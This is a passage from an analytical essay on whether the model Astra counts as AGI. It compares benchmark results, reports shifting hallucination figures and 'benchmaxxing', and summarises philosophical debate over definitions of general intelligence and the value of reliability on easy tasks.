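How far Astra appeared to have advanced also depended on the test. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. But Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, at first gave Astra the same score as Sol, 61, on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

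Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra did worse than Sol on Artificial Analysis's tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Astra also fell in the rankings on GDPval-AA, which covers workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis revised its index on 7 September, and Astra tied for first in the new version with Claude Fable 5.1, both scoring 53.

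These results are consistent if Astra improved enormously at mathematics and unfamiliar games but much less at ordinary office work. The flat average and the lower scores matter more than the mathematics to a claim that Astra can do the full range of human cognitive tasks, although the mathematics is the natural evidence to cite for a breakthrough.

OpenAI also changed some of its published figures after the launch. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's figure for Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 51% on its own test, down from 92% for Sol. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis both found a large improvement, but their figures for Astra differ by a factor of twelve, so neither shows how often Astra makes things up in general.

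Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy attributed the shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. This practice can make a model look more reliable than it will be in ordinary use. It matters little for ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6% and the final version 99.9%. ARC Prize recorded both scores, at different levels of reasoning effort.

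### The argument that AGI came earlier

Some researchers think AGI arrived before Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks it arrived with the early large language models, according to the science writer George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting text takes so much knowledge of the world that a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He separates generality from skill, so a system can be general and still do many things badly.

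Seven months before Astra's release, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argued in Nature for the stronger claim that existing language models already had general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and their two colleagues, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, informally defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.

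Chen and his co-authors wanted to judge machines as people judge each other, without a decisive test. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their reasoning that people infer understanding from conversation, behaviour and problem solving, rather than by looking inside each other's heads, and become more confident as the evidence accumulates.

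Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they used:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They judged that leading models had reached the first two levels. They didn't require the superhuman level, since almost no one reaches it. They also didn't require perfection, because people make mistakes too, or a humanlike mind, because an intelligent alien might think very differently.

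This method has a clear advantage over Huang's announcement, because readers can see which achievements were counted and dispute them. Its weakness is that the achievements together are strong evidence only if the narrow ways of reaching them are unrelated. Conversation, exams and olympiad problems all have enormous numbers of written examples, so training on text helps with all three.

In the same month, AI GameStore tested models on games, for which there are fewer written examples, and the best model scored less than a tenth as well as the median person. Chen and his co-authors could reply that a person who is hopeless at games still has general intelligence, but many of the games needed memory or planning, as presumably do many of the "almost all" cognitive tasks in their definition. The result is good reason to think the commentary was premature by its own definition. Astra's ARC-AGI-3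 score weakens this objection for later systems, though Astra might not do as well on the GameStore games.

### Replies to the commentary

The blog post *Turing cycles* objects mainly to the question of whether AGI has arrived. It says the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that brings to mind superintelligence and film robots. It also treats human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities" rather than one thing, so machines can have it in one sense and not in another.

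That is a fair criticism of the headline, but vague terms can still have clear cases. Chen and his co-authors granted that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but pointed out that people don't need one to recognize that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. The post is a stronger argument against announcing a date for AGI's arrival, because the many abilities involved improve at different times rather than all arriving on one date.

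On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin disputed the comparison with how people judge each other. In his example, a shopper can tell at a glance that something in a grocery store is fruit, but would be right to stop trusting a glance if many people had spent years making things that looked like fruit. Similarly, a good answer from an unaided person is strong evidence of intelligence because a person has few ways to produce it without intelligence, but a machine may have other ways.

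Maudlin is right that this isn't bias against machines. His example supports closer inspection, but he went further and said he would never accept good output alone as proof. Repeated success on tasks unlike anything in a system's training would be like cutting the fruit open. It would make an imitation much less likely, though it wouldn't rule one out.

Another philosopher, Daniel Story, thought the commentary's definition had shifted. The commentary began with the tasks humans can do, then dismissed the demand for a body as anthropocentric. It argued that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it answered questions by radio. Story replied that the alien might be intelligent and still fail the commentary's definition, since some human cognitive tasks involve controlling movement. The definition could avoid this problem by excluding movement from the start, as Hendrycks and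 colleagues did.

Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, suggested that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them flexibly. The commentary had anticipated this objection, arguing that the Oracle of Delphi would be intelligent even though it answers only when asked and never acts on its own initiative. The commentary added that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not part of intelligence. Conner thought neither remark dealt with the concern, and wrote that he would press a student who argued this way for "significantly more detail and argument".

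A perfect oracle might meet Chen and his co-authors' definition of AGI, but it could not meet the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires autonomy. In their commentary, slow learning does not rule out intelligence, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. That difference in learning time does matter under ARC Prize's definition, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

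Others argued that performance is the wrong kind of evidence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus wrote that success at individual, often well-known tasks is not enough evidence of general intelligence, and that commentators had changed the historical meaning of AGI. His objection to well-known tasks is a good one, because a model may have memorized the answers, but it is less convincing when the tasks are new.

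In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argued that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour. On this view, establishing AGI would require evidence that a system does something this mechanism cannot fully explain. The Lovelace Test similarly requires a system to create something its designers cannot explain.

This standard is too demanding because no program could meet it, however general. Knowing that a model predicts the next token also does not show what computations it uses, or whether those computations work only on familiar exam questions or on nearly everything.

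### Strange intelligence

Sceptics often respond to a claim of AGI with a screenshot of a ridiculous mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) explain why one such mistake proves little. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence becomes more general as the range of goals and environments grows.

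Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the common picture of a single scale running from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. Any such scale depends on how its designer divides up and weights the tasks, so two equally reasonable scales could give the same system very different scores. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", a mixture of superhuman abilities and surprising failures that doesn't match the human pattern.

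Their main example is the adversarial image, a picture altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Critics took such errors as proof that image classifiers had learned nothing real about the objects. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested another explanation. They altered images so that a classifier would mislabel them, gave each image that wrong label, and trained a new classifier on the results. The training set looked mislabelled to people, but the new classifier did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

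The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help identify real objects, although people can't see them. The original classifier made its mistake by relying on information that is usually reliable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

They draw the same lesson for enthusiasts. A system's high score on an IQ test does not show that it has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in people. Neither Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 nor one absurd answer is enough to show whether it can manage an office.

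The rule against generalizing from one kind of task is slightly too strict. Benchmark scores correlate strongly across language models, so a high score on one test makes a high score on another more likely. The strength of this inference depends on how different the tasks are, and researchers have measured few correlations outside the kinds of test on which developers already try to raise scores.

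Many failures on ordinary tasks are also much stronger evidence against AGI than a single failure. If AGI means doing roughly everything people can do, a system that often fails at easy human tasks doesn't qualify, however strange and impressive its other abilities are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would rather abandon the category of AGI than let human tasks set the standard. Their position is coherent, but it doesn't support Brockman or Huang, because both used the term.

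### Reliability on easy questions

On this view, useful evidence would show how often a system fails across many different tasks, rather than whether it can succeed or fail once. In November 2026 Google released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of easy questions. According to *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, its 544 text and image prompts cover 20 basic capabilities. In one prompt, the system must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

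The exam tests whether a model can answer such questions, and slight variations on them, every time. Google wrote that leading models had made significant progress over the previous six months, but its announcement included no scores.

Scoring for consistency can distinguish models with the same average accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 95% of prompts correctly. One makes its errors at random, while the other always fails the same 5% of questions. If a test gives credit only when a model gets all five versions of a question right, the model with random errors scores about 77% and the other still scores 95%.

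The lower-scoring model is not necessarily less useful. A user can ask the model with random errors the same question five times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 99.9% of the time. Asking again doesn't fix the other model's blind spots, though a user who knows about them can avoid those questions.

Small error rates matter most in long jobs. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, will finish a 20-step job without a mistake about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 36%. A model can therefore solve a very hard mathematics problem and still be a poor choice for processing invoices. Checking its own work would help only if the model can recognize its errors.

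Reliability on easy tasks should count at least as much as success on hard ones when judging whether AGI has arrived. A system could be fully general without solving FrontierMath problems, which almost nobody can solve, but it would lack an ordinary human ability if it couldn't dependably read a neon sign. A hard new proof may be more informative than easy tasks when judging whether AI research is advancing toward AGI, because it can reveal an ability that no earlier system had.

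People also make mistakes. In the study of altered riddles, they answered only 80.5% of the supposedly straightforward versions correctly. A fair standard for Astra would be not zero errors but the human error rate on the same questions under the same conditions.

The choice of questions also affects the result. Google is running a competition until 15 December for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. These will help developers find weaknesses, but developers can't use them to estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the questions are chosen for being ones that models fail. That estimate would require a random sample of the questions people ask.
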